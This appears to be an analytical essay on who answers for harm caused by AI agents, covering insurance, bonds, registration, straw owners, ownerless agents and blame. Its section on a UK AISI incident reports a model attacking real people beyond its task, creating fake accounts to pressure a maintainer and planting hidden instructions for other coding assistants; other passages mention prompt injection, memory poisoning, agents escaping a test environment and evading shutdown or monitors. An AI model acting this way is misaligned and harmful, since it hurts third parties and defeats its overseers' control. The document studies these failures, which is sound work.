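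**Compulsory insurance** works well if the insurer can observe how carefully the operator supervises the agent. For a policy that covers the whole $1,000,000, the insurer would charge at least $20,000 without supervision, $10,000 with spot checks and $2,000 with full review. With the cost of supervision added, the poor operator faces the same totals as the wealthy one, so both choose full review. The operator must also pay the premium to run the agent at all, so someone who expects to earn less than $4,000 from it will not run it.

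If the insurer cannot observe supervision, the premium is the same whatever the operator does. An insured operator then has no reason to spend even $50 on spot checks. Victims are still compensated, but the chance of an accident doubles from 1% to 2%. A deductible, the part of each loss that the operator has to pay, restores some of the incentive. With a deductible of $10,000, the operator goes back to spot checks, as it would without insurance, and the insurer pays the other $990,000. To get full review, the insurer would still have to inspect the agent's logs or set conditions for cover.

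Insurers generally do not pay for harm that their customers cause deliberately, so an operator who uses an agent to commit fraud may leave the victims with nothing. Coverage may also be hard to find. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording drafted by the company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

**A surety bond** is a bond company's promise to pay valid claims against the operator up to a fixed amount. The bond company then recovers the money from the operator, which an insurer normally doesn't do. The operator therefore still bears the penalty, as when a platform slashes a stake, but doesn't have to deposit the whole sum in advance. A bond required by law could also protect bystanders who never used the platform.

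A bond company risks losing money on an operator who cannot repay it, so it would probably either refuse to guarantee $1,000,000 for somebody with $10,000 or ask for collateral. This excludes operators with few assets, including careful ones. Bond companies commonly require the owners of a small company to guarantee repayment personally, so the owner with $10 million and a company for each agent would have to repay the full $1,000,000.

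Kevin Werbach proposes **tiered registration** in *Agents, Inc.*, with requirements that depend on an agent's risk. A legislature could, for example, let an agent that only summarises documents register for free, require a bond for one that spends other people's money, and require full insurance for one that controls industrial equipment. A uniform rule would either price out hobbyists or leave dangerous agents without enough cover.

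Registration lets a victim find out whom to sue and, if officials check the paperwork, whether there is money to collect, but it does not itself take money from anyone. The tiers are hard to assign because an agent's tools and instructions can change in minutes. MJ Rathbun wrote code for open-source projects, which might have put it in the lowest tier until it published an attack on someone. Requirements based on what an agent can do, such as publish or make payments, would be harder to evade than requirements based on its stated purpose.

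A **peculium** was a fund that a Roman master let a slave manage, often to run a business. People who traded with the slave could sue the master for unpaid debts, but usually only up to the value of the fund plus any benefit the master had received. In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), Ugo Pagallo suggested a digital version for artificial agents. An operator might set aside $50,000 for an agent, and people could check the balance before dealing with the agent.

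The cap weakens the incentive to take care for operators who own more than the fund. Someone with $10 million and a $50,000 peculium takes only as much care as a $50,000 loss would justify, which in the example above means spot checks instead of full review. The fund helps if the operator would otherwise have hidden or spent the money, and if the law makes it large enough. A $250,000 fund would make full review worthwhile.

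Roman law could hold a master liable in full, without the cap, if he had ordered the transaction or put the slave in charge of a business. An operator who instructs an agent to make a particular deal is more like a master who ordered a transaction than one who let a slave trade independently. Roman law treated wrongs such as theft and property damage separately from trading debts, and the master had to pay for the damage or hand the slave over to the victim. Handing over an AI agent would barely penalize the operator, who could keep a copy.

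*How to Count AIs* proposes the **A-corp**, or algorithmic corporation, a company owned by humans and managed by AIs. It could own property, sign contracts and appear in court. A victim could sue the company without finding out which copy of which model had acted, and the company's human owners would be on record. According to the paper, the risk of losing the company's property would also discipline the AIs, since a loss would leave them with fewer resources for their goals.

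The owners' incentives are weaker. If they put $10,000 into an A-corp that causes a loss of $1,000,000, they lose $10,000, and the victim bears the other $990,000. In an ordinary small company, the victim could also sue a careless manager. An A-corp's managers are AIs, and an owner who only invested may not have been careless. An A-corp could therefore protect its owners better than the companies people can already form.

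A legislature could require each A-corp to carry insurance or a minimum amount of capital. It could also limit shareholders' protection from liability. In 1991 the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that once a company's money runs out, shareholders should pay for harm to outsiders in proportion to their holdings. With ten equal owners, each would owe $99,000 of the missing $990,000. They would have a reason to ask, before investing, how the AIs run the company. But the victim might have to collect from ten people, some of whom could be judgment-proof too.

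## When does the trail end at the wrong person or at no one?

Hu and colleagues expect penalties to reach a responsible operator less and less often. They call this principal erosion and describe three levels of it. At Level 1, which covers today's commercial AI services, an identifiable operator can bear the consequences. At Level 2, agents delegate to other agents until the human at the start of the chain becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for conduct they hardly understood or controlled. At Level 3 there is no operator, such as when an agent was started by another agent, was launched by an online collective, or was abandoned but is still running.

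### Are agents losing their operators?

Hu and colleagues write that the agent economy is "trending toward Levels 2 and 3", but give no figures over time. Their one field case is Spore.fun, an experiment with self-funding agents that two of them had studied. Lopez wrote in November 2026 that existing technology would allow an agent to move money into a wallet only it controlled and copy itself to an independent server, but that nobody had yet documented an agent doing both.

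The evidence for a loss of control is better. OpenAI lost control of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and MJ Rathbun's operator barely supervised the agent. But neither case fits the three levels well, because the levels combine two separate questions, whether others can find the operator and whether the operator controls the agent. OpenAI was a well-known company that others could sue, even though it had lost control of its agents. Nobody could find MJ Rathbun's operator, who could have switched the agent off at any time.

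| Can others find the person? | Does the person control the agent? | Example | What a penalty achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A shop that runs its own sales agent | The shop has a reason to correct the agent |
| Yes | No | A straw principal | Someone suffers, and the agent carries on |
| No | Yes | MJ Rathbun's operator | Nothing, because it never arrives |
| No | No | An agent whose unknown owner has died | Nothing, and nobody could have acted on it |

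Some developments make operators easier to find or stop. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which most agents rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a few companies could cut off many agents. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service as a project. According to Lopez, it is meant to let others verify who is behind an agent, roughly as domain names and security certificates do for websites.

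A move towards Level 2 is plausible, since companies are giving agents longer tasks and more freedom to delegate. A move towards Level 3 is still a forecast. To test that forecast, someone would have to record what share of each year's harmful incidents investigators traced to an operator who had been in control.

### Real people who lend their names

When an agent is registered to a straw principal, the registered person is not the one responsible for it, even though no technical rule has been broken. He et al. describe an instigator who pays or coerces a real person to pass the identity check, or steals that person's identity, and then runs agents in their name. Because the binding is genuine, a lawful trace works as designed but leads to the wrong person, and the protections against forged bindings in China's system do not help.

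The system checks each person's identity once, however many agents that person later registers. Suppose a straw charges $200 to go through the check. An instigator who then runs fifty agents in the straw's name pays $4 for each. If every agent required a new check at the same price, the fifty would cost $10,000, but an honest operator with fifty agents would also need fifty face scans. Registering an extra agent requires an action from the registered person. He et al. say this confirms the person's continuing consent, but it doesn't rule out straws, who consent because they are paid.

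He and his colleagues assume that a black market will develop, because every system of real-name registration has produced one. They cite *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), a study by Kurt Thomas and colleagues of 27 merchants who sold Twitter accounts in bulk. During the months they were active, these merchants registered an estimated 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam, and they earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in total. Most of the merchants' accounts were made by software and had passed only weak checks, so the study is better evidence of the demand for false identities than of the use of straws.

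Bank accounts are a closer comparison, because opening one normally requires proof of identity. A money mule lets criminals move money through an account in the mule's own name. In December 2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported on a six-month operation in which the authorities identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for every recruiter. Even with strict identity checks, then, investigators are left with many people who only lent their names. The ratio doesn't show how often recruiters escape, because one recruiter may use many mules.

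Penalties could discourage people from becoming straws, who register agents for someone else in return for a fee, but many potential straws have little to lose. Someone with $2,000 in savings who sees a 5% chance of losing it all expects to lose $100, and will accept a fee of $200. A ban on registering agents would hardly matter to a person who never wanted one. A cap on the number of agents per person would make straws more expensive to use, but it would also restrict large honest operators.

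Finding a straw can still help an investigation. He and colleagues say that reaching the responsible party may take a second step outside the identity system. Investigators could ask who paid the straw, who paid for the agent's computing and where the agent's instructions came from. MJ Rathbun's victim did not even have a straw to investigate.

### When an outsider takes over the agent

An outsider who hijacks a registered agent uses somebody else's identity without paying for it. One method is prompt injection, where the attacker puts instructions into material the agent reads. Hu and colleagues cite a related attack that used ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents and succeeded 98.2% of the time in tests. Agents with good reputations are attractive targets because customers and other agents trust what they send.

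He and colleagues argue that nobody can blame an innocent operator for an action that their agent's key never signed. In a takeover, however, the agent's key does sign the action. The Chinese system guards against hijacking while the operator is registering an agent, but its designers leave later theft of the operator's device or keys out of their analysis. A trace would therefore lead to the registered operator, who would have to show that someone else was controlling the agent.

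Penalising that operator is easiest to defend if they neglected security. Suppose a takeover would cause $20,000 of harm, and spending limits and better password storage would cost the operator $200 a year. If these precautions cut the yearly chance of a takeover from 3% to 1%, they prevent $400 of expected harm a year. Making the operator pay for the harm gives them a reason to take these precautions, which they wouldn't have if they could always blame the hacker.

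The remaining 1% is harder to justify as a punishment. If it comes from a flaw in the model, the operator cannot fix it, and the penalty will only affect whether they use an agent at all. The developer can fix the flaw, so there is more reason to make them pay. One could still argue that a careful operator should compensate the victim, because the operator chose to run the agent and could have bought insurance. But that argument is about who should bear bad luck, and it doesn't justify banning the operator or lowering their rating.

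Sometimes the fault lies with a third party. Only Moltbook, for example, could have kept its agents' access keys from outsiders, however careful the owners were. The economist James Broughel gives a similar example from email. A penny charge per message would have ended spam, but much spam came from hijacked computers, whose owners would have received the bills.

Courts could presume that the operator is responsible and let the operator rebut this with evidence of a break-in and of reasonable precautions. Operators would then have a reason to keep good logs. But a dishonest operator could invent a break-in, so records held by a host or another service would be more convincing than the operator's own. Smart contracts usually cannot distinguish a takeover from the operator's own misconduct, so a contract that slashes a stake whenever an agent breaks a rule will also slash it after a takeover.

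### One job, two operators and a sub-agent

The trail can also divide when agents hire one another. Suppose a bakery's agent hires a marketing company's agent to find wholesale customers. The marketing agent starts a sub-agent, which uses a leaked password to copy a hotel's guest records. The hotel spends $40,000 on repairs and on warning its guests. Whom the hotel can hold accountable depends on how the sub-agent is connected to the two businesses.

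With **inherited binding**, the sub-agent uses the marketing agent's key, as China's system allows. A trace then leads to the marketing company and not to the bakery, whose agent has a different key. The trace works only if the hotel's website demanded a signed proof or the sub-agent signed its actions in some other way.

The two businesses may have a contract setting out who pays if something goes wrong, but the hotel is not a party to it and normally cannot enforce it. Under the common law, a business is usually not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor it hires, unless it ordered them or chose the contractor carelessly. The contract matters if the hotel wins against the bakery, for instance because the bakery's agent supplied the leaked password. If the marketing company promised to cover such claims up to $10,000, the bakery can recover that amount and must pay the other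 $30,000 itself.

Suppose that the marketing agent hired the sub-agent on an open market, from a seller with no registered owner, and paid in cryptocurrency. The trail from the sub-agent ends at a wallet. If the hotel can trace the job back to the marketing company, it can still try to show that the company was careless to hire an unidentified agent and give it access to tools.

| Connection | Whom the hotel can identify | Who is likely to bear the loss |
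|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent shares the marketing agent's key | The marketing company | The marketing company, if the hotel proves fault and the company can pay |
| A contract between the two businesses, with the bakery at fault | The bakery, through the hotel's own evidence | The bakery, less whatever the marketing company must repay |
| No binding and no contract with a known party | A wallet, and perhaps the business that hired the sub-agent | The hotel, unless it wins a claim for careless hiring |

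According to Werbach's *Agents, Inc*, the law can work here only if there are ways to identify the responsible actors, trace causation and attribute authority. Where money or serious risk is involved, there must also be funds to settle disputes. A binding helps identify the responsible actors, and a contract can record what each agent had authority to do and who has promised to pay. Neither establishes that the sub-agent's break-in, rather than another intruder's, caused the hotel's loss.

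Longer chains of handovers are harder to follow. If each handover has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, investigators can trace a job through two handovers 81% of the time, but through five only 59%. An operator could add handovers to avoid responsibility. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, warn that a chain may become so long that nobody can meaningfully connect a sub-agent's act to the person who started the first agent.

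One remedy is to make a business answer for any unbound agent that its agent hires. The marketing company would then have a reason to make its agent check for a valid credential before hiring. The check takes little effort, and a victim would always find a known operator at the last bound link. The rule would not protect a victim if that operator were a straw or had no money.

### Agents left running, and agents built to have no owner

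*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes three ways in which an agent can lose its owner by accident. The owner may die, the owner may lose the cryptographic keys that control the agent, or the members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) that owns the agent may gradually stop taking part. A DAO is a group that manages shared money by voting on a blockchain. An ownerless agent on an ordinary rented server usually stops when the bill goes unpaid, but one on a decentralised network can pay from its own wallet. When the wallet is empty, the agent freezes until someone adds money, which could be decades later.

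*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as no longer needing a sponsor when it can acquire and spend enough resources to keep itself running. Its expected revenue has to cover the costs of using a model, storing data and calling other services. An agent with $3,000 and costs of $20 a day can run for 150 days without income. If it earns $20 a day, it can run indefinitely.

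The best-known experiments with such agents began in 2024, and researchers described them in 2025 and 2026. All of them turn out to have identifiable people nearby:

- **Truth Terminal** ran a social media account and obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, name its creator, the AI researcher Andy Ayrey. Supporters launched a token associated with the agent that briefly reached a value of $1 billion.
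- **tee_hee_he** had an X account and an Ethereum wallet whose passwords and keys were created inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), this kept developers from acting as the agent during the run. The enclave was set to release the credentials later, so the loss of control was temporary.
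- **Spore.fun** agents issue tokens to pay for their own operation and create new agents. Hu and Rong report that even the person who deploys one cannot stop it alone. Yet *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) names the developer, Marvin Tong of Phala Network, and explains that people who hold a parent agent's tokens vote on the characteristics of its offspring.

Spore.fun is ownerless in the sense that no single person can switch an agent off. A victim would still find people to sue, but each could blame the others. Hu and Rong describe responsibility as spread among designers, infrastructure providers, investors and the people who govern the network. Hu and colleagues disagree with Lopez about what counts as having an owner, so they treat Spore.fun as a demonstration of ownerless agents while Lopez says that no such agent has been documented.

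More deliberate cases may follow. Cowen and Pearson wrote in August 2026 that platforms already offered agents that had no activity logs or off switch and could copy themselves if someone tried to stop them. They also mention a contested argument by Shawn Bayern, a law professor, that someone could form a limited liability company, put a program in charge of it and then withdraw every human member. A trace would then end at a properly registered company with no human members.

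The law has little experience with trails that end at no one. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have existed for two thousand years. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom courts could question, prosecute and replace. Even an A-corp would have human owners on record.

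### Should services refuse agents that nobody answers for?

Rajagopalan's answer comes from the law of the sea, under which a ship with no nationality is open to enforcement for that reason alone. An agent that cannot show a registration would likewise be presumed unlawful, and any provider could refuse to serve it without first finding its owner.

Cowen and Pearson would start with computing, because no agent can run without it. A company that rents out servers would check for a credential before accepting an agent. They also suggest making people and businesses that deal with an unregistered agent liable for its conduct.

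Suppose an ownerless agent earns $25 a day and spends $20 on computing. If hosts that follow the rule refuse the agent and the others charge $35 a day, it loses $10 a day. With $3,000 saved, it could continue for 300 days, so refusal would work slowly. Hosts that still accept such agents should be able to charge more as more hosts comply.

Agents on private hardware avoid the check on hosts. A rule could still have reached MJ Rathbun if it had also covered model providers, GitHub and the blog's host. Cowen and Pearson concede that stolen credentials and providers who refuse to comply would leave further gaps. They also concede that the scheme would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

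Refusal also increases the demand for straw owners. An agent or its hidden instigator can regain access by paying someone to register as the owner, and Cowen and Pearson expect such people to have little money to compensate victims. Hu and Fangting wrote a work of speculative fiction about a 2035 Ethereum standard that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. In it, an agent satisfies the rule by assembling a fake owner from bought credentials and hired people, then names that owner as its heir. No documented agent has done this, but a human instigator could pay a straw owner without any new technology.

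Cowen and Pearson would also have agents deposit capital when they register, but they note that this is paradoxical for an agent without an owner. Unless somebody lends it the deposit, the agent must already have earned the money outside the system, which shows that it can manage without registering.

Broughel, replying to Cowen and Pearson, objects that compliance costs "fall only on the compliant". How serious this problem is depends on how many harmful agents need lawful services. Suppose registration costs $20 a year for each of 100,000 honest operators, or $2 million in all, and unregistered agents cause $5 million of harm a year. The rule's benefits exceed its costs if it prevents more than 40% of that harm. It may prevent less if the most harmful agents are also the best at evasion.

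Broughel does not conclude that governments should drop such rules, and would judge a rule by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. Banks, for example, have to check their customers' identities even though some criminals use false papers or shell companies. Broughel wants the rules to target conduct that nobody defends, and wants governments to make them openly through legislation. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders. It ended the programme in 2017 after admitting that legitimate businesses had suffered.

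Many unregistered agents would also be doing lawful work, sometimes for people with good reasons for privacy. A tiered system that required registration only for agents that move money or rent large amounts of computing power would exempt most of them, but it would not have covered MJ Rathbun.

### Could the deployer, the host or the model provider answer instead?

**The deployer** is the natural choice to hold liable if the agent had an owner when it started. The deployer chose to launch something nobody can stop, and continuing liability gives them a reason to include an off switch or an expiry date. Liability does little for victims once the deployer has died or vanished, so Rajagopalan would require financial backing before an agent may hold a wallet or make payments. If the deployer has to put up that money at launch, it will still be available to victims later.

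Cowen and Pearson argue that chance may determine whose agent causes harm, because thousands of people run OpenClaw agents with much the same default settings. A negligence rule might excuse all of them and leave the victim with nothing. Compulsory insurance would spread the cost. If 10,000 such agents caused $1 million of harm a year, each owner would pay about $100, plus the insurer's expenses.

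**The host** can stop an agent without knowing who owns it. An ordinary cloud company can close the account after a complaint. In a decentralised network, the owner of a machine cannot see what an agent is doing inside a secure enclave, and the agent may continue on another machine if the owner switches theirs off. Making hosts liable for every hidden act would probably drive out the careful ones, but hosts can comply with a rule that makes them liable if they keep serving an agent after a credible warning.

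**The model provider** can cut off an agent that depends on its service, which is more effective because agents are concentrated in three model families. But an operator can rotate between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and a provider held responsible for every customer's agent would have to monitor all its customers closely. No company can cut off an agent that runs a downloaded open-weight model on private hardware.

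Those who control an agent's money may have the most practical power. Hu and Fangting point out that the companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency, can freeze them. Stopping a program on the blockchain is far harder. After an attacker exploited a smart contract called The DAO in 2016, undoing the damage required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network. Freezing an agent's stablecoins requires only the issuer's cooperation and, like arresting a ship, gives a hidden owner a reason to come forward.

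## Do penalties on operators change what agents do?

Even a penalty that reaches the right operator achieves little unless the operator then corrects the agent or stops using it. Hu and colleagues doubt that agents themselves learn from sanctions, so the operator has to correct them. Ruan and Zhang build AgentCity on the expectation that most operators will correct their agents, and that the agent population as a whole will then behave acceptably without rules imposed from above. They call this "alignment-through-accountability".

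### Acceptable agents, unacceptable results

Penalties on owners work only if every agent can be traced to a real owner and the owner's loss exceeds the gain from misconduct. The owner must also be able to steer the agent, and most owners must want acceptable conduct. Ruan and Zhang concede that an owner willing to lose money can keep an agent misbehaving until someone detects it, and that a majority of ill-intentioned owners could take over the market's rule-making.

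Agents can do harm together even if every owner is reasonable. Suppose 200 agents draw on a shared pool of 50,000 units that gains 10,000 units a round. Each agent takes 60 units a round, which its owner considers modest. Together they take 12,000, so the pool shrinks by 2,000 a round and is empty after 25 rounds. No owner has a reason to correct their agent, because no agent's behavior looks wrong on its own. Ruan and Zhang themselves cite simulations in which the best language-model agents kept a shared resource from collapsing less than 54% of the time.

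AgentCity has a partial answer. The agents can vote for a limit of 50 units each, and the market can then penalise any agent that takes more. The project's funders can also withdraw if the whole group performs badly, which hurts every owner. But an owner who holds an agent back by 10 units bears the whole loss and gets only a two-hundredth of the benefit. Most of the restraint would therefore come from the voted limit, which is a rule for the group even if the agents wrote it themselves.

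### AgentCity's experiment

Ruan and Zhang preregistered an experiment to test their thesis. In it, 200 agents share a pool of resources for 200 rounds while they work through ten projects of 25 tasks each. The researchers give 60% of the agents a cooperative character, 25% a self-interested one and 15% an adversarial one. They planned to run each of four versions of the experiment ten times, with a different random seed each time.

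| Version | Rules | Who stands behind the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Nobody |
| Emergent | Written into the agents' prompts | Owners |
| Structural | Enforced by smart contracts | Owners |
| Full | Enforced by smart contracts, with economic incentives and simulated human judges | Owners and funders |

Fifteen adversarial agents join at round 100, and five of them vote as a bloc. At the same time, 20 well-rated agents leave and one finished project fails its quality check. A second experiment repeats the Baseline and Full versions with six population sizes from 50 to 1,000 agents.

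Ruan and Zhang predict that penalties will appear early and then become rarer as owners who lose money correct their agents. Of their predictions, this one bears most directly on their thesis, and they say that a rising rate of penalties would count against it.

The April 2026 version of the paper reports no results. It describes the experiments as in progress, although Ruan and Zhang had not yet chosen the main language model. The only completed runs it mentions are five-agent pilots, which showed that the set-up works. Ruan and Zhang promised results in a revision, but it is unclear whether they have published any.

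Even favourable results would not test the central step of the argument, that penalties lead owners to correct their agents. Penalties could become rarer because the software froze the worst agents or stopped giving them work, even if no owner corrected anything. No version of the experiment removes the owners while keeping everything else the same, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect. With ten runs per version, the experiment can reliably detect only very large differences.

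The larger problem is that the ownership and the judging are simulated. A simulated owner responds to a fine as the researchers specified, while a real one might rewrite the agent's instructions, withdraw the agent, treat the fine as a cost of doing business, or not notice it. Researchers could test this more directly by giving real operators an agent and a deposit, varying the penalty, and recording what the operators change.

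### More care, or fewer agents

Liability can reduce harm by leading operators to take more care over each task, for example by reading an agent's drafts, or to give agents fewer tasks. Shavell separated these effects in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, people who take proper care owe nothing, however often they engage in a risky activity. Strict liability makes them pay for every accident they cause, so they have a reason both to take care and to engage in the activity less often.

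An operator who is strictly liable and able to pay minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, as in Shavell's judgment-proof model:

x + p(x) · h

The operator runs the task only if its value, v, is larger than the result. If care doesn't change what the agent does, p is constant and the best x is zero. The operator then only has to decide whether to run the task, which is worthwhile if v exceeds p · h.

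In a hypothetical example, an operator has 100 possible tasks a month for an agent, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. Each task has a 0.6% chance of causing a $10,000 accident. Supervision costs $10 a task and cuts the chance to 0.2%, but only if the agent responds to it. The operator can afford to pay for any accidents, and victims can always find the operator.

| Operator pays for | Does the agent respond to supervision? | Does the operator supervise? | Tasks run | Expected accidents a month |
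|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes or no | No | 100 | 0.60 |
| Accidents caused by carelessness | Yes | Yes | 90 | 0.18 |
| Every accident | Yes | Yes | 70 | 0.14 |
| Accidents caused by carelessness | No | No | 100 | 0.60 |
| Every accident | No | No | 40 | 0.24 |

Negligence and strict liability both lead operators to supervise their agents more carefully, which accounts for most of the improvement when an agent responds to supervision. When it doesn't, the only remaining improvement comes from running the agent less, and only strict liability leads operators to do that. Under a negligence rule, a court cannot easily fault an operator for omitting supervision that would not have helped, so the operator carries on as before unless the court finds it careless to run such an agent at all.

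In the last row, the agent is just as likely to cause an accident on each task as it was without liability. The penalty has only reduced how often people use it. This can still be a good result, because each of the 60 abandoned tasks was worth no more than the $60 of harm it was expected to cause.

### What could the operator of Mythos 5 control?

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives some idea of how well operators can steer current agents. The institute, as operator, had given agents a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were turned off. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted against real people and organisations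 in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters.

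If that had been an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at the institute. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator answering its commands so nobody could be hurt.

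When the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, after about four additions, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still carried out the attack in every run. Telling the model that its target was a real person did not lower the attack rate.

A direct order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. They still found this worrying, though they note that such an order would usually be in the agent's main instructions, where it might have more effect. An operator can therefore make a particular act much less likely by forbidding it, but has to think of it beforehand, and few operators would think to forbid an agent to set up fake accounts and pressure a stranger.

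Choosing a different model may achieve more. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
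| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

On these figures, an operator who replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would remove nearly all of the problem without supervising anything. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also not entirely reassuring, because in its reasoning it mostly attributed stopping to practical obstacles and seldom to the harm. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model said in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

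Two other precautions, questioning an agent before trusting it and monitoring its reasoning, look weaker. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, though the size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 tended to make bad arguments for whatever let it continue. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI too, although human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in a separate incident, because the reasoning made its actions look justified.

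The experiments covered only hacking challenges, and the models ran without the filters that normally block such activity. These conditions are hard for an operator, who may find it much easier to direct an agent that books restaurants.

The institute's own response shows another form of care. It improved its monitoring and the security of its test environment, and internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. These measures limit what an agent can reach, so they can work even if its inclinations stay the same. They can still fail, since OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that had no direct internet access. The institute made these changes without a fine or a lawsuit, so its response is not evidence that penalties are needed to produce care.

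### When the blame lands on the nearest person

Inside an organisation, the person who takes the blame may have much less control than the institute had. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. They made a basic error and could not recover. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that this model's sensors could ice up and had begun to replace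 them, but not yet on this plane.

In another case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's factory-fitted safety features were off whenever that software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Punishing safety drivers may make others more attentive, but they cannot choose the car's braking system.

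Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when the fault was already known. Elish studies public blame, which may differ from legal liability, and a few well-known accidents cannot show how common the pattern is.

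*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) describes a milder version of this in ordinary jobs, based on interviews of about an hour and a half each with 16 American workers who regularly used AI at work. The six doctors made the final decisions themselves and accepted responsibility for them. The five bank employees, however, had to tell customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. One of them said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Two described bankruptcies caused by medical or insurance problems or natural disasters, which the software seemed to misjudge. They had few ways to add that information or change the result.

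The five people in management jobs could depart from the AI's schedules and recommendations but had to justify doing so. One said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Lee and colleagues call the general pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain answerable for decisions that have partly or wholly passed to the AI.

The study is small, and each role came from a different industry, so the effects of role and industry are hard to separate. Most of the systems were tools for decisions such as lending and scheduling, and unlike the agents in the AISI test, they do not operate across the internet. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost pay or a job over an AI's mistake. The interviews do show that a person can represent a system to others without being able to change it.

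This is a risk for companies that follow the common advice to name a person responsible for every agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) quotes the recommendation to "[n]ame a human accountable for every decision" from a September article by researchers at Oxford, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group. Naming someone makes the company easier to correct if that person can change the agent's permissions or stop it. Otherwise, the company has a convenient person to dismiss and less reason to repair the system.

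Blame can also shift from people to the agent. Fortune (2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group study in which staff were more likely to blame AI for mistakes when companies presented it as a colleague, and did their own jobs worse as a result. Holding people accountable may reduce that carelessness, as long as they have the authority to act.

### Whoever deploys an agent can decline

Operator liability can be defended even if nobody can steer an agent well. The operator chose to start the agent and expected to benefit from it. It seems fairer for the operator to bear the loss from an accident than for a stranger such as Shambaugh, who had no say in the matter, to bear it.

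The reply applies well to the operator of MJ Rathbun, who started the agent as an experiment and could have stopped it on any later day. It also applies to a bank that buys lending software, but not to the bank's employees, who could refuse only by resigning, or to the Air France pilots, who did not choose their aircraft's design. It therefore supports penalties on whoever decides to deploy the system, which in a business is usually the company itself.

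If competitors are liable too, a business has a weaker case for saying that it can't decline to use agents when all its competitors use them, because they face the same liability. Ignorance is a better excuse, since before the AISI tests, someone choosing between Mythos 5 and another model had little way of knowing how differently the two might behave. Published test results give operators the information they need to decline a particular agent, and make it harder for them to plead ignorance afterwards.

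The reply justifies the last row of the liability table. It is a good reason to make deployers pay and for them to use risky agents less, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to behave better because its operator has paid.

### Names and fines in human life

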